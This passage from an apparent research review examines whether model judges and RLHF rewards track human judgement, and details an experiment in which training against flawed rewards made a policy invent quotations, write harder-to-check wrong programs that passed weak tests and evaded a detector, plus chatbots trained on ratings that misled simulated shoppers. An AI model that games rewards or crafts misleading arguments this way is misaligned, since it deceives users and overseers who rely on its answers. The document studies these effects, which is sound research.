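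Forum replies that appeal to emotion also differ from other replies in many other ways. To isolate the effect of emotion, Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had GPT-4o rewrite arguments to be more or less emotional without changing their content. They started with 250 pairs of English and German arguments, with both arguments in a pair taking the same side of the same issue. Five people per pair chose the more convincing argument before and after the rewriting, and 11 models did the same.

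Added emotion usually did not change people's preferences, which stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument 8 percentage points more often than it hurt. In one German collection on subjects such as health and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. The models' preferences stayed the same in 48% to 68% of cases, and for nearly all models emotion helped more often than it hurt. But the models were poor at predicting which arguments people would find better with emotion added, scoring 0.32 to 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives about 0.33.

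This may be consistent with the forum result. Chen and Eger's arguments kept their reasoning when the emotion changed, whereas the forum replies that models so often rejected contained only emotion. The models may have rejected them for lacking an argument. If so, a policy that learned to add feeling to an otherwise ordinary answer might get the same reward from a model judge as from people, at least on average. The model judge would differ most from people on answers with no reasoning.

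### Playing the poster

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to read the exchange as outside observers and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. All eight were harder to persuade in this role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite said yes to 80% of the replies as the poster but only 20% as an observer, and it was no better at distinguishing replies that had changed the poster's mind from those that hadn't. The drop in yes answers was larger for replies that contained logical argument (24 to 26 points on average) than for those that didn't (14 to 20 points).

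The researchers suspect sycophancy, because a model playing the poster receives the reply as a message addressed to it. People usually show the reverse tendency, expecting a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. But the observers' judgments may have been sensible, since most replies on such a forum presumably fail and nobody told the models that half of these had succeeded.

In either case, changing the instructions moved the acceptance rate far more than switching between people and models usually does. Asking a model to "respond as the user would" to measure how easily users are persuaded could produce almost any answer. The observer's role brought the models' reactions to most textual features somewhat closer to people's, but the models still lacked the response to emotion, and replies that relied on emotion alone remained among the least effective.

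### A sympathetic defendant

Law offers a cleaner test of emotion because judges are supposed to ignore some of it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Participants decided an appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The materials came from the real case of Momčilo Perišić. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that the chief's support was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

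Spamann and Klöhn varied two things. Half of the participants received a precedent under which such proof was unnecessary, so that the conviction should stand, and the other half a precedent under which it was required. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and had helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's attitude had any bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. The differences and regression results in the paper imply these rates:

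| Defendant | Precedent | Judges upheld conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | For conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | For conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Against conviction | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Against conviction | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Across both precedents, the human judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93% of the time and the sympathetic defendant's only 56% of the time. GPT-4o upheld them 84% and 90% of the time, respectively, a difference in the opposite direction that could be due to chance. The students upheld each about 77% of the time.

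It is hard to call sympathy a general human weakness, because the law students read the same case as the experienced human judges and the defendant's character made no difference to them. If developers' raters behave more like the students than like those judges, a model judge would be a fair substitute for them in this respect.

The judges' result is also fragile, because with 31 judges the gap is only about six verdicts, nearly all in cases where the precedent favored conviction. The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it, which Posner and Saran call an anomaly that the small sample may explain.

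None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so reading those reasons would not have revealed its influence. Three judges also gave reasons that supported the opposite verdict to the one they chose. The judges had an hour for a file in which the trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words long. GPT-4o, which worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent, never gave reasons that contradicted its verdict in 100 decisions.

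Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide as the judges had. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but it often acknowledged the defendant's remorse and then dismissed it as irrelevant. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 for all four combinations. The defendant's character affected its decisions only when they told it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges, but they also report that the effect ran the opposite way, with GPT-4o more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic man. A researcher could not have made GPT-4o simulate the judges' weakness just by asking it to.

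Some newer models were more affected by how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran gave four of them the full case papers, at two settings each. In three of the eight runs (both of Llama 4 Scout's and one of GPT-4.1's), the model was more lenient to the sympathetic defendant. One run of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse, and the other four runs, including both of Gemini 3 Pro's, showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the subtle signs of sympathy, but this is doubtful because those signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

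It is also debatable whether the judges were wrong. If the letter of the law is the gold label, sympathy caused errors. Posner and Saran are not convinced that it should be, since experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad outcome, and the model decided like people still learning the job. Most raters of chatbot answers never face this problem so clearly, but it arises when they rate advice to a person in distress. Their emotional response may be bias or part of judging the advice well.

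Simulated jurors did react to emotional statements. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used GPT-5.4 to invent 12 jurors with different political views and 500 disputed criminal cases. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases. Twenty models played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions in total, with and without a statement in which the defendant expressed remorse, asked for sympathy or justified the act.

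The statement left most verdicts unchanged, from 68% with Kimi K2.5 to 86% with GPT-4o Mini. When verdicts did change, they often became harsher. The statement softened 15% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts and hardened 5%, while it softened 11% of Qwen3's and hardened 19%. The average verdict became harsher for 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors treated an expression of regret as an admission of guilt. More emotional statements led to milder verdicts in only a modest majority of models, and a match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background generally had more effect.

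Differences between the appeal and jury cases could explain the contrast. An appeal judge decides a point of law on which remorse has no bearing. A juror has to decide whether a defendant's story is credible, and a frightened account of self-defence is evidence as well as an emotional appeal. Wu had also given each model a personality and told it to consider the statement. The main experiment had no human jurors, so Wu compares the results with earlier research on real juries, in which displays of emotion also sometimes counted against the defendant. The models' response to emotion seems to depend on the role and the question, so one can't treat resistance to sympathy as a fixed property of model judges.

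### Scoring how persuasive an argument is

Persuasion researchers would save a lot of money if models could predict how much an argument will change people's views. Anthropic tried this in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), collecting arguments by people and by Claude models for 56 claims on subjects such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated their support again. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, was about as persuasive as the human writers. Emotional and rhetorical language was less persuasive than logic and evidence, even when the evidence was false. Hackenburg and colleagues later found similarly that supplying facts was more persuasive than moral appeals.

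When the researchers ran the same procedure with models in place of the participants, the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. The company published no figure, but it offered three possible reasons: models might favor arguments they had written themselves, give way to any argument out of sycophancy, or lack the understanding of social situations needed to judge the arguments.

Later studies suggest another explanation, that people barely agree with one another about persuasiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared pairs of arguments, and two people judging the same pair chose the same argument only 56% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.12. A model matched the majority's choice 72% of the time. The paper compares this with the 56%, but a fairer comparison is with the average share of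 people in the majority, which was 65%. The model still matched the majority more often than a typical person did.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports that human raters agreed little on how persuasive a speaker was (alpha = 0.19) and even less on how confident the speaker was (alpha = 0.04). A model can hardly match human ratings of confidence when the raters disagree this much with each other.

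This disagreement limits how well any model can do. Anthropic averaged the ratings of three people for each argument. If one person's rating has a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and even a perfect predictor can't correlate with that average by more than the square root of this number. With r = 0.12 and three people, the reliability is 0.36/1.24, or 0.29, and the highest possible correlation is 0.54. With 30 people it would be 0.90. The value of r comes from a different set of arguments, so these numbers are only a guide. But they show that a model could fail to correlate well with three people's ratings even if it shared every one of the tastes that people have in common.

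How much people disagree also depends on what researchers ask them. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), people judged which of two texts used more persuasive language, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.61. People can agree that a text is written persuasively without agreeing on whether it persuades them. In the study of persuasive dialogue, individual judgements varied widely but the overall ranking of the speakers was stable, so shared preferences do emerge with enough raters.

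Model-based tests of persuasion have multiplied since 2024, but they rank models differently. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. The tasks ranged from arguing honestly about social issues to talking a simulated person into donating money to a con artist. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Refusals to carry out manipulative tasks reduced the agreement by about a quarter.

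Dementaviciute and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of models with people found strong agreement on tests that score the arguments themselves, but mixed agreement on tests that measure changes in belief. Finding out whether training has made a policy's wrong answers more convincing requires a test that measures changes in belief.

### Hedged answers

So far the models have mostly seemed less sensitive to wording than people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found the opposite. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and added either a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". The facts in the answer stayed the same. Model judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in front of them. For correct answers written by GPT-4, they accepted these shares:

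| Model judge | Plain | With a confident phrase | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct answers that began with a hedge, although it could compare each one with the answer key. It also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged (11% instead of 18%). With hedged answers, it was stricter overall (c rose from −0.27 to 0.29) and somewhat worse at telling right from wrong (d′ fell from 2.37 to 1.84).

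Nine people did the same task on 100 of the questions, in three groups of three, with each group seeing one version of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on confident ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy, over right and wrong answers together, fell by about 10 points when the answers contained hedges. The human sample is so small that it could miss an effect of a few points, but it probably would not miss a 10-point one.

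All of these judges are now old models, and the penalty for hedging varied widely between them. When a judge had no answer key, the penalty could still determine which model it preferred. Llama 3 70B, which had lost only 3 points on the factual questions, preferred GPT-4o's answers to the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's 59% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 23%. The researchers did not ask people to make this comparison.

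The people in this study and the forum study had different jobs, which would explain why the results seem to contradict each other. In the forum study, assertive words helped with people and not with models. The forum posters had no answer key, and a writer's confidence was one of the few clues to whether the writer knew the subject. The nine annotators could look up the right answer, so they had no reason to care how sure the writer sounded. The forum study also counted hedging words, among other features, and found no clear link with success for either people or models.

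| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a reply has changed one's mind | Slightly more persuaded by assertive words, no clear reaction to hedges | No clear reaction to either |
| Checking an answer against a key | No reaction to either | Little reaction to confident phrases, sometimes a heavy penalty for hedges |

Models did not favor assertive wording in either study. They did penalize hedges, but only when they were marking answers. A model judge may treat "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a failure to answer, as a strict examiner would. However, the studies also used different models and different measures of wording, and no experiment has yet given the same people and models the same answers with and without an answer key.

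A policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge would learn to leave out its doubts even when it is probably mistaken, because a plain answer scores higher than a hedged one whether it is right (93% against 74%) or wrong (18% against 11%). People with an answer key would not teach it that, though they would not reward honest doubt either. But raters in ordinary RLHF seldom have a key, so in that respect they are closer to the forum posters. If assertive wording sways them even slightly, they could teach the policy the same overconfidence.

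## A training experiment that made wrong answers more convincing, and the dispute over it

In nearly all the comparisons so far, people judged text from a model that nobody had trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues trained a model to do so and reported that people then accepted its wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often. Their paper, published in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, is the most direct experimental evidence that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In 2026, ICLR published a critique by three researchers who had rerun part of the experiment after fixing what they considered bugs. In their version, training made the answers more accurate.

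### The tasks and the rewards

Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, the reading test, and APPS, the set of programming problems. For each QuALITY question, they kept only the right option and the most popular wrong one. The model being trained, Llama 2 7B, had to choose one and argue for it. This small open model from 2023 had first learned the format from 531 examples. For programming, they used DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which had first learned to imitate reference solutions.

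The researchers trained the reading policy twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan and colleagues had collected without a time limit. The general model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. No comparable collection of human verdicts existed for programming, so the programming policy received a reward of 1 if its program passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise.

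No one rated the policy's answers during training. Human judgement affected training only through the older ratings and the design of the two-test reward. The experiment therefore tested whether a policy that learns to exploit these substitutes for human raters also becomes better at fooling people.

### People's verdicts before and after training

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used the freelancing website Upwork to hire 45 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computing and electronics students who knew Python. After giving each person a trial of ten items, they kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They dropped readers who blindly agreed with the model, and programmers who submitted ChatGPT-style verdicts or wrote faulty tests. The remaining raters were probably more careful than average.

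Readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the whole passage on screen, while programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They rated their confidence that it was correct on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as accepting the answer.

Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers' pay also depended on their stated confidence. They earned $9 if they were certain and right or $1 if certain and wrong, $4 if 75% sure and right or $2 if 75% sure and wrong, and $2 if unsure. A programmer who guessed by tossing a coin would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming to be 75% sure and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage the unsure option, and they warn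 against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Raters' overall error rate, before → after | Change in share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
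| Programming, two tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The policies' accuracy barely changed. Raters on the reading task were already close to chance before the policies were trained, and their accuracy fell below chance after training with the task-specific reward model.

The first column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Because the reading questions had just two options, the policy must have given the same wrong answer both times. Only the argument changed, so it must account for the extra acceptances.

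One can also work out roughly what happened to right answers. The share of answers that raters accept includes right and wrong ones. Their error rate includes the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject. Subtracting the second from the first removes the wrong answers:

share accepted − error rate = right answers accepted − right answers rejected

If about half of the answers are right before and after training, a change in this difference equals the change in the rate at which raters accept right answers. On that assumption, the rate fell by about 10 points (6.0 − 15.6) with the task-specific reward model, rose by 2 points with the general one, and stayed almost exactly the same in programming. Training therefore made people accept many more wrong answers but hardly any more right ones. Explanations made Cai and colleagues' model judges more lenient towards both right and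 wrong answers, whereas the people in this experiment became worse at telling the two apart.

Each false positive rate rests on roughly 100 questions, so the difference between two rates is typically off by 7 points. Increases of 24, 24 and 18 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The programming result is the weakest because it comes from only ten people. To check whether a few gullible raters were responsible, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's errors before and after the model's training. Errors rose for 71% of readers with one reward model, 76% of readers with the other, and nine of the ten programmers. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, the last just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

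The raters also put at least as much effort into judging the trained policy's answers. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with the gold label as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the arguments remained unconvincing and often left raters unsure. This suggests the imperfect rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

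### How the answers misled people

The reading policy invented evidence before and after training, but the inventions became more convincing. Before training, they were sometimes irrelevant or supported the other option. In one example after training, about free access to research journals, the policy supplied made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained policy also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead a rater who went back to the story to check.

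Training also made the policy's arguments more consistent. Before training, they sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, and raters noticed. After training, they supported the same option throughout, and the mistakes were harder to notice, such as one false step in a chain of causes.

After training, the policy wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and more tangled loops and conditions. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. For a problem about giving change at a cinema, the untrained policy's program looked up a customer before the start of the queue, and the raters spotted the error at once. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it did not contain that error, and it passed all five tests the rater wrote.

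Wen and colleagues then tried to find faulty programs with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the policy trained with the two-test reward, although a similar detector had been almost perfect at finding faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### A reward that imitates a busy programmer

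In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs and no very large numbers or complicated strings. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the untrained policy could pass.

The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for the gold label and 0.63 between two people. Comparing 0.59 with 0.63 somewhat overstates how close the reward came to human judgement, because the highest possible correlation with one person's verdicts is √0.63, or 0.79, by the square-root rule used earlier for ratings of persuasiveness. The reward reached about three quarters of that maximum, and the gold label about three fifths.

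One program from the trained policy passed all four of a rater's tests, so the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. If the rater's tests had been a random sample from APPS, the program would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of passing all four. The policy had no access to the rater's tests, but the two tests it trained on were simple in the same way.

It is less clear that weak tests generally teach a model to write programs that only look right. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming tasks, once with each task's original tests (about three) as the reward and once with about 105 automatically generated ones. The original tests did reward wrong programs. An audit of one model's output confirmed that 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were wrong, while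 the rest had failed because of quirks in the tests. But the share of such programs did not grow during 400 steps of training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. On new tasks, the two trained versions of the main model scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

Both results could be right. A weak test gives the same reward to a correct program and to an incorrect one that passes, so the incorrect one gains an advantage mainly when the policy can't write a correct one, as in the earlier example of very hard questions. The policy solved only about a third of the APPS problems, so it may often have been unable to write a correct program. But Zhang also used smaller models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and no human raters, and either difference might matter more than how hard the problems were.

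### Stories cut to 482 tokens

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to study the same effect with AI feedback instead of human feedback. They started by rerunning the published code for the reading task with the general reward model, and reproduced the original training curves, in which the reward rises and accuracy falls slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original researchers had not known that their published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

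Chandna and colleagues then found that the code cut every story to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the average story has about 5,000. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, but that is 8.5 times the limit in the code. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and by its assessment, 86% to 88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A policy that answered correctly whenever it had the information, and guessed otherwise, would have scored only about 57%.

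The reward model had even less information, because the code gave it the question, the two options and the argument but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story, so its scores must have reflected very little true quality. The policy could therefore hardly have learned to answer correctly, and arguing more convincingly was almost the only way left to raise its reward.

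The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, truncating about a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the program limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder for raters to read. They did not rerun this task, but would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

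They reran the reading task with the general reward model. This time, both the policy and the reward model got the full story, which required a switch to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The policy wrote its reasoning before choosing an answer, instead of afterwards. The reward model got new instructions based on those of Khan and colleagues, including their marking of genuine quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

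Some of this improvement may be unrelated to honesty. Accuracy in the new run starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some early answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, so part of the later rise probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within the limit.

### The limits of the critique

The critique tested one of the three training setups and used no human raters. Its evidence about the cause is also incomplete. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as one would expect, but it did not fall as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the fall, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which. (Each full run took eight powerful processors about three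 days.)

This run contradicts the claim in the critique's own summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original policy's exploitation of its reward. If that were true, the exploitation should have returned when Chandna and colleagues removed the information again. Elsewhere they conclude, more modestly, that a result is fragile if it disappears with a slightly newer model or slightly different instructions. That seems fair, as does their point that restoring the story made a very large difference to accuracy.

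They also defined the problem as a rising reward with falling accuracy, which is not quite the effect that Wen and colleagues measured in people. A policy whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments improve would pass the critics' test and still mislead more people. The same could happen in the corrected run, where 28% of the answers were still wrong. With the general reward model, the original raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. Applying these rates to the corrected policy gives the range of possibilities:

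| Policy | Wrong answers | False positive rate | Wrong and accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | about 50% | 46.7% | 23% |
| Original, after training | about 50% | 70.2% | 35% |
| Corrected, if its errors are no more convincing than before | 28% | 46.7% | 13% |
| Corrected, if its errors are as convincing as the original policy's | 28% | 70.2% | 20% |

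In either case the corrected training would leave people with fewer false beliefs than before. But in the last row they would be just as bad at noticing the remaining errors as the people in the original experiment. With only gold labels, the critics couldn't tell the last two rows apart.

### The reply from the original researchers

The original researchers replied that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. They agreed that the leading laboratories probably have the resources to train on long texts, but thought many other companies do not. They also said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text.

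The reply about cutting may describe practice accurately, but it doesn't show that cuts this severe are common. A developer who noticed that nearly nine in ten training questions were unanswerable would presumably fix that first.

The argument about time is more interesting because the experiment was meant to represent hurried raters. In three minutes, a person reading at a typical 250 words a minute could read about 750 words, or around a fifth of an average story. They could also search for a quotation and notice that it isn't there. A reward model without the story can do neither, so it imitates a hurried reader poorly. The human verdicts behind the task-specific reward model don't fit the argument either, because they came from people with no time limit. These people hadn't read the stories, but they had Khan and colleagues' tool for checking quotations. The reward model had no such tool,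 so invented quotations could earn as much reward as real ones, and inventing evidence became one of the policy's main methods.

Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these choices. This is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy got a shortened version, so few readers would have realized that the reward model did not get the story.

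The two sides also mean different things by "unintended". Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with experiments that produce deception deliberately, by instructing a model to deceive, giving it malicious examples or designing a reward for it to abuse. They gave no such instructions or examples, and they never rewarded deception itself. They also did not set out to make a policy convincing to a weaker checker, which is the aim of prover–verifier training. In this sense the effect on people was unintended. But they also wrote that the effect arises from a standard training process. In their reply, they instead called the experiment a model organism, meaning a model that researchers build with a known flaw in order to study it, and described the flaws in the reward as part of the design. An experiment with a deliberately flawed reward can show what such a flaw leads to, but not how often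 the rewards that ordinary developers use have one.

### What survives

The bugs affected how Wen and colleagues trained the policies, not how people judged the answers. The raters had the full story to read or a program they could run, and they did not know which version of the policy had produced each answer. They accepted far more wrong answers from the policy after its training, and nothing in the critique casts doubt on that measurement. The result shows that optimising a policy against a flawed automatic reward can make people worse at judging its answers, even when they try just as hard.

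The experiment does not support the claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, at least for the reading task. The policy had too little information to be right, and the reward model could not reward it for being right. The starting model also had unusual room to argue better, since it was small, had been trained on 531 examples, and was often incoherent. A current chatbot already argues well before anyone collects ratings of its answers. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, selecting replies for persuasion helped small open models much more than it helped extensively trained commercial ones.

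The programming result is better supported. The two-test reward ran each program, so it contained real information about correctness, and most problem descriptions were complete. But Wen and colleagues built the reward to check programs the way their raters did, so a policy that learned to satisfy it was likely to satisfy the raters too. The result is still useful to a developer whose automatic tests are about as thorough as a busy programmer's. Its weakness is the sample of ten people, since one more unaffected rater might have raised the p-value above the significance threshold.

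Chandna and colleagues accept the theory that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback. They doubt whether the incentive has much effect when paid raters judge answers in an ordinary training process.

### Later evidence

No published study appears to have corrected the experiment and repeated its before-and-after comparison with human evaluators. Several later studies avoid one or another of the disputed flaws.

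In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a policy learned to exploit a weaker model judge even though both saw the complete mathematics problem and the judge could solve about two thirds of such problems itself. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. So a policy can exploit a rater that sees the full text. Chandna and colleagues stopped their corrected run after 536 steps, while accuracy was still high, and accuracy might also have fallen in a longer run. But no people judged the mathematics solutions, so nobody knows whether the ones that fooled the model judge would have fooled a person.

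Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closer to the human side of the question. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. The shopping chatbot could see a table with the true features of three products, and the customer could not, so the policy always had the information it needed to be honest. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and rated the conversation before finding out how good the purchase was. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

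- no purchase: 0
- a product that lacks what the customer needs: −1
- a suitable product: the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid

If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8. During training, satisfaction rose while the average purchase score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed two televisions had the high resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

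Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing the likely outcome of the purchase. Real participants made better choices and were more satisfied when they used these chatbots than when they used ones trained on immediate ratings. This supports the idea that a policy trained to get high ratings from someone who can't check its claims will serve real people badly, even if it has the correct information. The study is not a replication, because a model supplied the training ratings and the simulated customer could check nothing, whereas a hurried reader can check a little.

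*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used similar shopping conversations and reported that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and true statements that left a false impression. This result also fits the theory, but the paper measured what the policy wrote, not whether people became worse at judging it.

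### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would train three versions of the same current model, giving each the full story every time and changing only the source of the reward. One version would use a reward model that can't see the story, as in the original experiment. The other two would use reward models that see the whole story and learn from human verdicts, with a three-minute limit for one and no time limit for the other. The version trained on hurried verdicts would be the real test, because its reward would reflect an ordinary human weakness without any text missing.

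| Training reward | False positive rate if human haste is enough to cause the effect | False positive rate if it takes missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without the story | Rises | Rises |
| Full story, verdicts given in three minutes | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Full story, verdicts without a time limit | Rises less or not at all | Stays about the same |

New raters would then judge answers from each version and from the starting model under the original three-minute limit. As in the original, the comparison should cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, a more accurate policy's errors would be on the hardest questions and might seem more convincing for that reason alone. The researchers should also train each version several times and publish their predictions in advance, as Zhang did.

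The experiment would need about 390 independent judgements of wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise from around 47%. If the policy is right 72% of the time, finding that many different wrong answers would take at least 1,400 questions. Raters would also have to see as many right answers, or they could score well by rejecting everything. Four versions, including the starting model, would therefore require 3,120 judgements, costing at most $9,360 at the original rate of $3 each. Two sets of training verdicts as large as the original's 8,525 would cost up to another $51,000. If each of the three trained versions needed five training runs as long as the critics', the 15 runs would take about 8,600 processor-hours.

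Several model judges could assess the same answers under the same instructions for very little extra money. The human raters' verdicts would show whether training on hurried people's judgments makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Adding the model judges' verdicts would show whether a researcher without human raters would have noticed the effect.

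## Weaker models as substitutes for hurried people

Collecting people's verdicts for training would be the largest human expense in that experiment. A model could supply as many verdicts for under $200, but an accurate one would be useless because the experiment depends on the mistakes that haste causes. Researchers could instead use a simulated rater, a model judge that they deliberately limit or instruct so that it makes the errors people make. The best evidence that this can work comes from school mathematics.

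### The prover–verifier game

In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed training a strong model to prove its answers to a weaker one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a training method for language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader would notice any mistake. Training against human readers is slow and expensive, so they used a small model instead and hoped that solutions it could check would also be easy for people to check.

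The small model, called the verifier, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. A much larger model, called the prover, has to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. It is instructed to be either helpful, writing correct solutions, or sneaky, writing wrong ones. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were school word problems with known answers.

In each round, the verifier first trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, using gold labels, and learns to score the right ones higher. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains against it in both roles by reinforcement learning. Both models start the next round from their original state, but the verifier's training set now includes solutions from earlier provers, so it can learn to resist the tricks that worked before.

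In the most successful version, the reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. With invented scores, it works like this:

| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Correct | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

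Even in the helpful role, the prover receives −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores below average, so its solutions have to be correct and also score well with the verifier.

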